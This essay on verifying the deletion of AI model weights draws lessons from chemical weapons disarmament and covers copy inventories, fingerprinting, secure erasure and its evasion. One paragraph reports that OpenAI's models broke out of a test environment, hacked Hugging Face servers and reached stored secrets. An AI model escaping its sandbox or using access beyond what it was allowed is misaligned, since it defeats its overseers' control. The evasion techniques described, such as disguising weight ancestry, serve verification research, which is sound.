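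The delegate also called an October 2025 decision a dangerous precedent. It allows Syria, in exceptional cases, to destroy chemical weapons quickly where they are found. The decision still requires verification, and the OPCW says that the methods must preserve evidence of past attacks. Leaking munitions in an unstable country may be too dangerous to keep for long, but destroying them still removes evidence of what the programme made.

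Israel has already destroyed some of that evidence. After Assad fell, its aircraft bombed what its foreign minister called residual chemical weapons capabilities, to keep them away from extremists. The strikes may well have reduced the danger, but no inspectors counted the weapons first, so it will be difficult to establish what was destroyed. Iraq created the same problem on a larger scale in 1991.

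### Iraq destroyed its weapons before anyone could count them

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and set up a body of inspectors, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), to oversee the work. Iraq declared some of its weapons but secretly destroyed many of the others in the summer of 1991, and it began to admit this only in March 1992. It did not admit to having made biological weapons until 1995.

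Iraq had therefore broken a disarmament order by disarming. Inspectors could no longer count the weapons, so they had to work out what should be left from a sum:

$$\text{remaining} = \text{made or imported} - \text{used in war} - \text{destroyed under supervision} - \text{destroyed in secret}$$

If Iraq had destroyed everything, the answer would be zero. But every term on the right was uncertain except the quantity of weapons destroyed under supervision, and an error in any of the uncertain terms would either look like a hidden stockpile or conceal one.

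Iraq declared, for example, that it had used about 19,500 chemical bombs in the 1980s, mostly against Iran. An Iraqi air force document suggested that the number was about 13,000. Hans Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, told the Security Council in January 2003 that this left some 6,500 bombs unexplained, which could have held about 1,000 tonnes of agent. Inspectors could not tell from this gap alone whether Iraq had hidden the bombs or its officers had kept poor records during a long war.

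Inspectors did better where destruction had left solid remains. Iraq had imported 819 Scud missiles from the Soviet Union, and UNSCOM accounted for all but two of them. It had the import figures, and inspectors could dig up and count engines and other parts from the missiles that Iraq had destroyed in secret. UNMOVIC later used fragments from a burial site to account for most of the 157 biological bombs that Iraq claimed to have destroyed there.

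The destruction of liquids was much harder to verify. Iraq declared that it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and had destroyed it in 1991. Chemical tests might detect anthrax poured onto the ground at a particular place, but they would not reliably measure how much. In 2003 Blix said that Iraq had provided no convincing evidence of the destruction. He added that this did not prove the anthrax still existed. The American and British governments treated such gaps in the evidence as signs of hidden weapons and invaded that March.

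The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, as it had claimed. Inspectors had been unable to confirm this in nearly 12 years. Iraq had kept them out for about four of those years, from late 1998, and had lied so often about other things that few governments would take its word. The claim was broadly but not entirely true, since soldiers later found several thousand old chemical munitions, most of them corroded. Iraq may have lost track of many of these.

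An AI laboratory could make the same mistake with good intentions. Suppose its managers decide that a model is dangerous and overwrite every copy before inviting inspectors. Iraq's bombs left casings, but the inspectors would find only random data, which would look the same whether the drives had held the model, something else or nothing. They would also have no trustworthy count of the copies that had existed. A laboratory that expects to have to prove the deletion should therefore stop using the model, secure the machines and let inspectors make an inventory before it deletes anything, even though this keeps the dangerous weights in existence for longer.

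### Libya and Salisbury

Libya joined the Convention in 2004, when Muammar Gaddafi was trying to repair relations with the West. It declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, and inspectors oversaw the destruction of thousands of empty bombs. It seemed a model of voluntary disarmament. In 2011 rebels overthrew Gaddafi, and within months the new government declared more mustard agent and several hundred artillery shells filled with it. Inspectors confirmed the find in January 2012, and Libya finished destroying the shells two years later. Gaddafi's government had let inspectors into the country for seven years while keeping these weapons off its list. As in Syria, inspectors learned of the undeclared weapons only after a change of government.

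Russia's case involves a much smaller quantity. In September 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile of nearly 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, someone in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed by Soviet chemists. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not say where it came from. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied involvement. That summer a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after spraying herself from a perfume bottle that contained the agent. If the bottle held 4 grams, that was one ten-billionth of the weight of Russia's declared stockpile. If Britain is right, Russia had either left some Novichok off its declaration or made more later, and even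 the most careful verification at its destruction plants could not have ruled out either. This case is perhaps the closest chemical weapons come to a copied model, because an amount small enough to fit in a pocket could kill.

### The traces that hidden weapons left

The weak point in all these cases was checking that the state had declared all its weapons, even though chemical weapons are about as easy to trace as any contraband a state might hide. The searches that succeeded relied on a few kinds of trace.

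Chemical residue lasts a long time, so tests can reveal an agent even after much of it has broken down. In August 2025 inspectors sampled decaying barrels buried in Syria, and laboratory tests found a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown product. Four more samples, taken in January 2026, contained a second agent. The UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* had already described separate evidence of nerve agent at a site that Syria had never declared.

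Production methods leave traces too. Abdulghany reports that in May 2026 the teams recovered hexamine, which Syria's chemists added when making sarin to absorb the acid that the process creates. Few other producers are likely to have used it this way, so when investigators found hexamine after attacks, they treated it as a signature of the government's sarin. They could now compare those earlier samples with hexamine stored close to munitions and other ingredients.

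The munitions were also recognisable. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that the bombs matched those used in attacks on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and that the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013. Investigators had studied fragments from those attacks years before anyone found an intact example. A used weapon leaves evidence of its design, even when the rest of the stock remains hidden.

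Inspectors also got information from documents and people. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq feared what he might reveal, and within days it led inspectors to a chicken farm where it had stored boxes of weapons documents. Inspectors used those papers, like the ones in Syria, to work out where to look and which earlier statements to doubt.

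A hidden copy of a model would leave no residue in the soil and no casing to dig up. Using it might reveal characteristic behaviour, much as the Ghouta rockets revealed their design, but there would be no behaviour to detect if the copy stayed switched off. Documents and people's memories are the evidence most likely to survive. Engineers remember where they put backups, and companies keep records of storage they have bought and files they have moved. An inspector would need access to both the people and the records, which in Syria became possible only after a change of government.

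## Finding and counting every copy of a model's weights

A laboratory that had to prove it had deleted a model would first need to list every copy of the weights, much as a state declares its chemical weapons. The list would record the machine that holds each copy, the copy's format and the people who can read it. Proposals for verifying AI agreements offer little help with this, because they mostly track chips rather than files. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers activities that use thousands of AI chips for months at a time. A stored copy uses no AI chips, so inspectors could account for every AI chip in a country and still miss it.

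### Where copies arise in ordinary work

Developers often copy weights for innocent reasons, mostly to avoid losing the model in a crash or to make it answer quickly. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for a report on protecting weights from theft (RAND, 2024). The report considered five settings: training, research on trained models, the developer's own use, public access over the internet, and "on-premises" use, where another organisation runs the model independently. These settings produce copies in at least ten kinds of place.

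| Place | Why a copy is there | Who could list it |
|---|---|---|
| Training storage | The training program saves the weights at intervals, so that a crash doesn't waste the whole run | Training team |
| Research servers | Researchers test the model, compress it or train it further | Each research team |
| Memory of serving machines | The chips need the weights at hand to answer requests | Operations team |
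| Disks of serving machines | A local copy lets a machine restart quickly | Operations team |
| Data centres in other regions | Nearby machines answer faster, and the service survives a local failure | Operations team or cloud provider |
| Backups | Someone may delete or damage the main copy by mistake | IT staff or a storage company |
| Cloud partners | The partner sells access to the model | The partner |
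| Outside evaluators | Some tests need the weights and not only the model's answers | The evaluator |
| Customers' own hardware | The customer wants to keep its data in-house | The customer |
| Staff machines | Somebody once found it convenient | Possibly nobody |

The saved versions from training, which engineers call checkpoints, are easy to overlook because nobody uses most of them. A long training run can leave dozens, each a slightly different model. Those from the first week may be nearly useless, but any from the last few days would be about as capable as the finished model. Checkpoints often include extra numbers the training program needs to resume where it stopped, which make it especially easy to continue training. A declaration that listed only the released version would omit all of these checkpoints.

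Serving machines hold more copies, but these are easier to find. Suppose a company runs a model on 1,000 groups of chips. Each group holds the full weights in memory, split among its chips, and if each also keeps a copy on disk, there are 2,000 copies. The company can list these machines because it has to route customers' requests to them. But the total may change by the hour as machines start up and shut down with demand, so the company would need to freeze the system before an inspector could count the copies.

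A developer whose models run on a partner's cloud may not be able to count the copies itself. Amazon, for example, sells access to other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. According to *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, a help page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, Amazon runs each provider's models in a dedicated account that the provider cannot access. This protects customers' data, but a developer ordered to delete a model would have to rely on Amazon to report how many copies are there.

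When a Bedrock customer tunes a model on its own data, AWS makes a private copy for that customer. Some tuning methods produce only a small file of changes, which is useless without the original model. A tuned model normally stays in one Region, Amazon's term for a geographical group of data centres. But customers can copy some types to other Regions, and anyone who receives a shared model has to copy it before using it (AWS, *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region*, 2026). Amazon presumably has records of all these copies, so an inspector could probably get a full list of the copies on Bedrock, but only with Amazon's help.

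Copies on customers' own hardware can be even harder to find and count. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that the briefcases held the weights of o3, then one of OpenAI's leading models. By August the model was running on a supercomputer called Venado, on a classified network, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Scientists from two other nuclear laboratories also use it.

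OpenAI could truthfully declare the copy of its model's weights on Venado and still have no way to let a foreign inspector see it. The American government is very unlikely to admit an inspector to a machine it uses for weapons research. Venado has no connection to the wider internet, which makes a stray copy less likely, but the inspector would have to take that on trust too. Vox reports that the laboratory replaces its supercomputers every three to five years, so an inventory would need to record what happened to the old disks and whether anyone had moved the weights to a new machine.

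Finding and counting every copy would be much easier at a laboratory with good security. RAND recommends keeping weights only on servers, not on local devices such as laptops, and regulating and monitoring copies across the developer's network. It considers centralising all copies on a small number of monitored systems critical, because many other protections depend on this. An inventory depends on it too. A developer that had logged every copy since training began could produce a list and the evidence behind it. If it started logging only when the deletion order arrived, it would be in nearly as weak a position as Iraq was in 1992, because it would have no log of earlier copies.

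### Confirming a declared copy with a hash

Once a copy is on the list, an inspector can confirm its identity with a cryptographic hash, a short string of digits that a standard program computes from a file. One common type, SHA-256, produces 256 bits however large the file is. The same file always gives the same hash. For two different files, the chance of a match is about

$$2^{-256} \approx 10^{-77},$$

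which is small enough to ignore.

The developer would declare a hash for each file that makes up the model. The inspector would run the hash program on the server and compare the results. A match would confirm that the declared file was there, and the inspector would not need to see or take away the weights, which a developer would want to keep secret. This is much quicker than drilling into a chemical shell for a sample, but the inspector has to trust the machine that computes the hash. Weights in a chip's memory would take extra work to check, because the serving software splits and often rearranges them.

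A hash is useless for finding copies that someone has altered, even slightly, because hash functions are designed to give a completely different result after any change to the file. Changing the last digit of one parameter in a trillion-parameter model would change the hash, but the model would behave identically for all practical purposes. Saving the same numbers in a different file format, compressing the model, training it further or encrypting the file also changes the hash. A matching hash is therefore very strong evidence that a file is a copy, but inspectors learn almost nothing about whether it is one when the hashes differ.

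### Recognising models made from the original weights

Researchers can often recognise an altered copy by comparing the numbers themselves. The simplest method treats each model's weights as one long list and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Identical models score 1, and models that two teams trained independently score close to 0. Further training usually changes each weight only slightly, so the score stays high. Compression rounds the weights, which also leaves the score high. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) tested a version of the open model Mistral-7B compressed to about 4 bits per weight. It scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

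Their tool reads only part of each file. It takes 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers from each matrix it samples, using the same positions in every model, and combines the cosine score with three other measures. For a model of about 15 gigabytes, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes, or 2 per cent at most. An inspector could therefore check a large collection of files fairly quickly, and a developer might object less to a comparison that exposed so little of its model.

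Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 107 unrelated pairs of models and 13 pairs that the publishers' documents showed to be related. It made no errors. The lowest probability it gave a related pair was 0.94, and the highest it gave an unrelated pair was 0.66. They describe this as "no errors at this scale", and the qualification is right because only 13 of the pairs were related.

The tool can also deal with merged models, which hobbyists make by averaging several models together. Because it samples the same positions every time, the sample *y* from a merged model is roughly the same mixture as the model itself:

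$$y \approx \alpha_1 x_1 + \alpha_2 x_2 + \dots + \alpha_n x_n, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

Here the *x*'s are the parents' samples and the *α*'s are their shares, which the tool finds by least squares. For Monarch-7B, whose maker had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still did not certify the model as a merge, because two of the parents were very similar. The method needs a list of possible parents, but an inspector enforcing a deletion order would already know the most important one, the model covered by the order.

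These tests mostly involved models that nobody had tried to disguise. One easy disguise is to shuffle a model's internal units. Each layer of the relevant type multiplies its input by one matrix, *W*<sub>in</sub>, applies a simple function and multiplies the result by another, *W*<sub>out</sub>. If someone reorders the units in between, using a shuffling matrix *P*, the model gives the same answers, but the numbers are in different places. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, found that this removed about 95 per cent of the cosine signal. Their own method compares the product of the two matrices instead, and the shuffle cancels out:

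$$(W_{\text{out}} P^{\top})(P\, W_{\text{in}}) = W_{\text{out}} W_{\text{in}}$$

The method then subtracts a component that independently trained models also have, compares what remains layer by layer and averages the results. An average near 1 means the two models share an ancestor.

| Model compared with its possible parent | Score |
|---|---|
| Small test models, compressed to 8 or 6 bits | 0.999 |
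| Small test models, trained further | 0.980 |
| Small test models, with 30 to 70 per cent of their numbers pruned | 0.937 |
| Llama 2, after Meta trained it for chat | 0.995 |
| Code Llama, after extensive further training on code | 0.336 |
| Seven models that others trained independently in Llama 2's shape | 0.0004 or less |
| Small test models, distilled from the parent | 0.002 |

Distillation, in the last row, trains a new model from scratch to imitate another model's answers. The new model may have much the same abilities, but it inherits none of the original's weights, so comparing weights cannot detect distillation. Comparing answers can, although *TokenPrint* (2026) had difficulty telling a model's exact parent from closely related models that way. Anyone drafting a deletion order has to decide whether a distilled model counts as a copy.

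Comparisons can also fail when a model's shape has changed. Thakur and Khoury's method works only on models with the same number of layers and the same width. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match for a model whose developers had extended it from 32 layers to 48. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that when developers shrank Llama 2 by removing whole structures, the cosine measure lost nearly all its signal and another weight-based measure stayed below 0.58. The paper's newer method scored close to 1 on every model changed only by further training.

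An evader could also train a model to hide its ancestry. Thakur and Khoury tried this on small networks. Bringing the score down to the detection threshold reduced the network's performance by 1.5 per cent, and getting it reliably below the threshold reduced performance by 12 per cent. The results may be different for large language models, but a state that wanted to keep a forbidden model would surely accept a loss of 1.5 per cent. It could also encrypt the file, which would make the weights look like random data and defeat every method described here until someone found the key.

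Even a clear test result may not settle a dispute. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of a model from Huawei and one from Alibaba, two Chinese technology companies. Unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7 on that measure. Huawei denied copying, the group's analysis went offline, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party could repeat the analysis. Governments would have more at stake than Huawei and Alibaba did, so they would need to agree beforehand on the test, the threshold and who runs the test. The OPCW's members similarly approved each destruction plan in advance.

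Inspectors might also choose a different threshold. *modelDNA* is designed to avoid false accusations above all other errors, so it reports nothing in doubtful cases. That makes sense for a public website, but an inspector who could follow up a doubtful match by questioning engineers would probably accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer copies.

### The chance that somebody kept a copy

All these methods need a file to examine, and the most worrying copies are the ones nobody has shown to an inspector. How likely is it that at least one exists? Suppose 500 people or systems had access to the weights, and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of keeping a copy, by accident or on purpose. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one copy survives is

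$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{500} \approx 0.39,$$

or about 39 per cent. The figures are only illustrative, since nobody has good data on how often people keep files they should have deleted. But 0.1 per cent is not an obviously pessimistic guess, given that it includes forgotten backups.

With 50 people or systems instead of 500, the chance falls to about 5 per cent, and with 10 it is about 1 per cent. Reaching 1 per cent with all 500 would require each to have a risk of about 1 in 50,000, which seems very hard to achieve and impossible to demonstrate. Limiting access early is therefore much more promising than trying to make everyone more reliable later. It has to happen before the copies exist, because revoking someone's access doesn't delete a file they have already saved.

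The assumption that the risks are independent could be badly wrong. If all 500 came from a single backup system that might have been misconfigured, the chance of any copy surviving would be only 0.1 per cent, but as many as 500 copies could survive together. The calculation also leaves out deliberate cheating by the organisation. A government that wants to keep a model needs to decide only once and make one copy, and reducing the number of engineers with access would barely affect the chance of that happening.

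### Stolen weights

A developer can't declare a stolen copy it doesn't know about, so a verifier would have to assess how well the developer had protected the weights since they were created.

RAND describes five levels of security, each defined by the attackers it should stop. The second level should stop most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers. The third should also stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, the fourth most operations by leading state agencies, and the fifth those agencies' top-priority operations. A government that wanted to rule out the possibility that another government had already stolen the model would presumably insist on the fourth or fifth level.

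The measures become steadily more restrictive. At the third level, staff can work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and fewer people have access. At the fourth, hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. The size of the file helps here. If the limit were 1 megabit per second, a 1-terabyte model would take

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12} \text{ bits}}{10^{6} \text{ bits per second}} = 8 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 93 \text{ days}$$

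to get out, which would give the developer a reasonable chance of noticing.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which extends the same framework to the know-how behind the models, suggests that most leading developers might already take the measures its lower levels require, but those levels don't cover attacks by capable states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists protecting weights from theft among the tasks that need to start early. Starting early is especially important for deletion because better security in 2027 would not bring back weights stolen in 2025.

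RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The first was Meta's LLaMA in March 2023, which somebody posted publicly within about a week of Meta giving the weights to approved researchers. The other was a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version. That file would not have matched the hash of the original. Both leaks apparently began with people outside the developer whom it had trusted with a copy.

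Newer attackers may be AI models. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models (O'Brien, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*, 2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, which are typically passwords and access keys. A thief who uses a stolen key can look like an authorised user in the logs, so after a breach like this a developer would have to investigate before it could rely on its own records of who had copied what.

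Employees pose a different kind of risk. RAND points out that a foreign agency can approach an employee without revealing who it is, and can invent a story to suit that person's beliefs. If a model were ordered destroyed, some engineers who had spent years on it might think this was a terrible mistake, and an agency could offer to help them save it.

### Openly released weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can find and count every copy. In October 2026 Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. No declaration by Mistral could cover the copies that others had downloaded. RAND leaves published models out of its security recommendations because protecting particular copies no longer has any value.

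Download counts don't solve the problem. One company might download a model once and copy it to 100 machines, while an automated test might download it 100 times and keep nothing. Even a perfect list of the people who had it would not help much. If 10,000 people each had a 99.9 per cent chance of obeying a deletion order, the chance that all of them would obey is

$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.000045,$$

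or about 1 in 22,000. Many would also live in countries that had not agreed to the order. Governments have tried to control the movement of software and data across borders before, and Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that such controls have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

Users also make new models from open ones and publish them. Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier finding that more than 60 per cent of its models had no documented parent. Hugging Face could use a tool like theirs to find and remove many of the versions made from a banned model. This might be worth doing because it would make the model less convenient to get, but it would not remove the copies on private drives.

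## Erasing a machine and proving that it is erased

When an inspector can reach a machine that holds a copy of the weights, erasing that copy is routine engineering. Companies often erase drives before selling or recycling them. It is harder to convince an inspector that the copy is gone if the inspector suspects the company would rather keep the model.

### Clearing, purging and destroying storage

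The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a guide to erasing storage, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025). The July draft sets out three methods, and NIST issued the final version that September.

| Method | What it involves | Whom it should stop | Can the drive be reused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwriting every location the user can reach, or a factory reset | Someone reading the drive in the normal way | Yes |
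| Purge | Using the drive's built-in erase commands, or destroying its encryption key | A laboratory with the best available equipment | Usually |
| Destroy | Melting, burning or breaking the drive down completely | The same laboratory | No |

If a rival government might try to recover the weights, only purging or destroying is good enough. People used to overwrite hard drives as many as 39 times, but the draft advises against this because it adds very little protection. A strong magnet does not reliably erase flash memory, which stores data as electric charge, and shooting a drive leaves much of it readable.

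The draft also warns against shredding or grinding drives that hold anything but the least sensitive data, because even a small fragment can now hold a lot of data. A memory card that stores a terabyte covers about 165 square millimetres, so a fragment 2 millimetres across could carry more than 20 gigabytes. Leaving that much readable would be disastrous for a hospital's patient records, but it matters less for model weights, because 2 per cent of a model is not much use without the rest. Melting the fragments would still be a cheap way to remove the remaining risk.

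Overwriting has a particular weakness on flash drives. Flash cells wear out, so the drive's controller spreads the writing across them and keeps some cells in reserve. When a user overwrites a file, the controller typically puts the new data in fresh cells and leaves the old data where it was until it needs the space. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, of which the user can reach only 900. If a server had 60 terabytes of usable flash storage in the same proportion, the drives would really contain

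$$60 \times \frac{1{,}024}{900} \approx 68.3 \text{ terabytes}.$$

The extra 8.3 terabytes could hold eight copies of a 1-terabyte model. Normal software can't read that space, but a laboratory that removed the memory chips might be able to.

The erase commands built into many drives are supposed to reach the reserve cells as well. Chandramouli and Hibbard point out that anyone using these commands has to trust that the manufacturer implemented them properly. That trust is reasonable for a company wiping its own drives, but probably not for an inspector dealing with a state that could alter the controller's software to report success without erasing anything.

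The memory in AI accelerators, the chips that run the model, is easier to erase because it loses its contents when the power goes off. While the power stays on, the weights can remain in memory after the program that used them has finished. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024) reports that GPUs do not clear their memory between users, so the supercomputing centre it describes runs a clearing step after every job. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that Nvidia's chips also have a protected mode, called confidential computing, in which the memory manager overwrites freed memory using cryptographically signed commands.

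Chandramouli and Hibbard wrote NIST's guide for owners who want their data gone and fear that a stranger will recover it from a discarded drive. They assume that the owner knows where its sensitive data is, and they leave finding it outside the guide's scope. They also consider it unnecessary, in most cases, to sample a drive's contents after erasing it. Both choices are sensible for an honest owner, but an inspector enforcing a deletion order has to allow for an owner who is trying to cheat.

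### Destroying the key instead of the data

A developer can also keep the weights encrypted and later destroy the key, which is called cryptographic erasure. The encrypted file stays on the drive, but nobody can read it. Many drives encrypt everything they store and keep the key inside, so they can destroy it in a fraction of a second, however large the file is.

Someone who had the scrambled file could try to guess the key. If the key were 128 bits long and the attacker could test a billion billion keys per second, finding it would take on average

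$$\frac{2^{127}}{10^{18} \text{ per second}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{20} \text{ seconds} \approx 5 \text{ trillion years}.$$

Guessing the key is therefore hopeless unless the encryption method has a flaw. The weak points are how people handle the key and the data. The developer must have switched encryption on before first writing the weights to the drive, since an earlier unencrypted version could survive in the reserve cells. The developer must also destroy every copy of the key, including any in a backup. Drives often encrypt the main key with another key, in which case destroying every copy of the outer key is enough, provided nobody has saved the main key separately. The final version of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* clarifies when an organisation may rely on keys managed outside the drive, which are harder to track.

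A big advantage of cryptographic erasure over the other methods is that it works on copies nobody can find. If a developer had encrypted every backup of a model with the same key, destroying that key would make all of them useless, including any on a forgotten tape.

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) extends this to data derived from other data. It deals with the memories of AI assistants, which summarize what users tell them and later write new summaries from the old ones. Deleting a user's message leaves the summaries in place. In the paper's system, Linera, the key to each summary depends on the keys to everything the assistant read when writing it. Destroying the key to one message therefore locks every summary derived from that message, and nobody has to find the summaries first.

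Linera was tested on 71 secrets that users had asked the assistant to forget, against an attacker who had every stored file and all the current keys. After ordinary deletion, the attacker recovered 70 of the secrets. When each item had its own independent key, the attacker still recovered 67, mostly from summaries. With Linera, the attacker recovered none, but a lot of other information was erased too. When the assistant summarised whole conversations, deleting 1 per cent of the messages made 73 per cent of the summaries unreadable. This fell to 3.8 per cent when it summarised four messages at a time.

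A developer could probably protect a model's compressed and further-trained versions in the same way, by making their keys depend on the original's. Erasing the original's key would then make those versions unreadable too, which would be welcome because a deletion order would presumably cover them anyway. But the developer would have to set this up before anyone made the derived models. Ameur and colleagues also note that no storage scheme can undo copying done before the deletion request. This is a serious limitation for weights, because a machine normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and anyone with enough access while they were decrypted could have saved a readable copy.

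Another problem is that a dishonest developer could keep a copy of the key. A strong key is typically 256 bits, or 32 bytes, which an employee could write on a slip of paper as 64 letters and digits. A terabyte is already easy to hide, and the key is about 30 billion times smaller. An inspector who accepts the destruction of the key and lets the scrambled file survive therefore has a much smaller thing to search for. The developer could split the key among several custodians in advance, so that no one person could keep all of it. It is safest to destroy the key first, which takes almost no time, and then destroy the drives as well.

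### Filling the memory with random data

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) presents a way for small wireless sensors that might contain malicious software to prove that they have erased their own memory, without anyone taking them apart. The method works because a device with room for *M* bits cannot store *M* bits of random data and anything else as well.

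In the simplest version, the verifier sends *M* random bits and the device sends them all back. If the device had kept *b* bits of its old contents, it would have had no room for *b* of the random bits and would have to guess them. It would guess correctly with probability

$$2^{-b},$$

which is already about 3 in 10<sup>39</sup> when *b* is 128. Greater computing power would not help. But all the data has to travel twice, so Perito and Tsudik also designed a version with a short reply:

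1. The verifier generates enough random data to fill the device's memory.
2. It sends the data, and the device writes it over everything it had stored.
3. Only after that does the verifier send a short secret key. (In the original design, the key is the last part of the random data.)
4. The device uses the key to compute a keyed digest, a short string that depends on both the key and every bit of the data, and sends it back.
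5. The verifier computes the same digest and checks that the two match.

The verifier has to send the hash key after the device has received all the random data. With an ordinary hash, which has no key, the device could process the data piece by piece as it arrived, discard each piece, and return the right answer with its old contents untouched. If the hash depends on a key the device doesn't yet have, the device can't start early and has to keep the data. It can't save space by compressing the data, because random data does not compress.

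Perito and Tsudik tried this on a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory. Sending the random data took about 59 seconds, and computing the digest took between 28 and 95 seconds, depending on the function they used.

They also suggest a shortcut in which the device computes the digest over a random selection of blocks. The chance of catching a device with missing blocks follows the same formula as the chance of finding fakes in a sample of chemical shells. In their example 51 of 5,120 blocks are missing and the verifier checks 512, which gives a probability of about 99.4 per cent. (They print 99.94 per cent, which seems to be a slip.)

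The proof holds only if the verifier knows exactly how much memory the device has, nobody has altered the hardware, a small program in read-only memory carries out the steps, and no other machine helps the device during the test. Perito and Tsudik remark that no software test of this general kind can work against someone who can modify the hardware.

### Testing an AI server

Take a server with eight accelerators that have about 190 gigabytes of memory each, or 1.5 terabytes in total, and 60 terabytes of disk. Over a link that carries 100 gigabits per second, filling the accelerators takes

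$$\frac{1.5 \times 10^{12} \times 8 \text{ bits}}{10^{11} \text{ bits per second}} = 120 \text{ seconds},$$

and filling the disks takes

$$\frac{60 \times 10^{12} \times 8 \text{ bits}}{10^{11} \text{ bits per second}} = 4{,}800 \text{ seconds},$$

or 80 minutes, if the disks can write that fast. The verifier has to keep everything full at the same time. Otherwise the owner could park the model on the disks while the verifier tested the accelerators, then move it back. The whole test would take about 82 minutes, plus the time for the checks.

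Those checks can be quick. A 1-terabyte model would take up about 1.6 per cent of the server's 61.5 terabytes, so by the same sampling formula, checking about 420 random blocks would reveal the missing space with 99.9 per cent probability. For a version compressed to half a terabyte, the verifier would need to check about 850 blocks. The verifier can generate the random data from a short secret number and regenerate any block it wants to check, so it doesn't have to store all 61.5 terabytes.

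The weakest part of the test is the figure of 61.5 terabytes for the server's total storage. If the true total were even 2 per cent higher, the owner could keep the whole model and still answer every question correctly. The calculation left out main memory, which could easily add 2 terabytes, and the flash drives' reserve cells, which might add 8 more. The verifier therefore has to open the case and count the parts, and has to learn the flash drives' physical capacity from someone other than the owner. Even then, filling all the storage that the server can reach won't show that the reserve cells have been erased.

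A server is easier to test than a sensor in one respect. Malicious software might need only a few hundred bytes, so even a small unerased area of a sensor's memory could hide it, and the test program itself has to occupy some memory. A leading model needs hundreds of gigabytes, so the verifier can leave a few gigabytes for the operating system without giving the owner room to hide a model, although a 32-byte encryption key would easily fit there.

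An owner might also store the accelerators' share of the random data on an extra disk that the verifier hadn't noticed, and leave the model in the accelerators. Timing would help to expose this, because an accelerator that reads its own memory at 4 terabytes per second gets through 190 gigabytes in about 0.05 seconds, while bringing the same data in over a 64-gigabyte-per-second connection takes about 3 seconds. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, propose a similar test, which uses the speed of hashing to tell whether data is in a GPU's own memory. They designed it to be useful even if the owner had tampered with both the GPU and its host computer. They describe their measurements as "heuristic indicators" and not as proofs, so an inspector should treat a suspicious delay as a reason to look inside the machine.

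### Keeping other machines out of the test

A server can defeat the procedure with the help of a second machine. It keeps the model, passes the random data to the second machine and forwards the verifier's questions there. Perito and Tsudik assumed that their sensors would maintain complete radio silence, and suggested that the verifier might jam the sensors' signals. For a server in a rack, the verifier could unplug every cable except the power cable and the verifier's own link, and check for wireless equipment.

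*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to verify erasure by timing the device's answers. After the device has filled its memory, the verifier asks for one randomly chosen block at a time and accepts the answer only if it arrives within a strict time limit. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 metres in a microsecond. If the limit is 10 microseconds, an accomplice more than 1.5 kilometres away can't receive the question and return the answer in time. The proof holds even if the accomplice has unlimited memory and computing power and helps freely between questions.

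The more questions the verifier asks, the more of the memory it can be sure has been erased. In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) used 71 timed questions, enough to guarantee that a device had erased 90 per cent of its memory, with one chance in a thousand of being wrong. They considered a 99 per cent guarantee impractical because it would take hundreds of questions.

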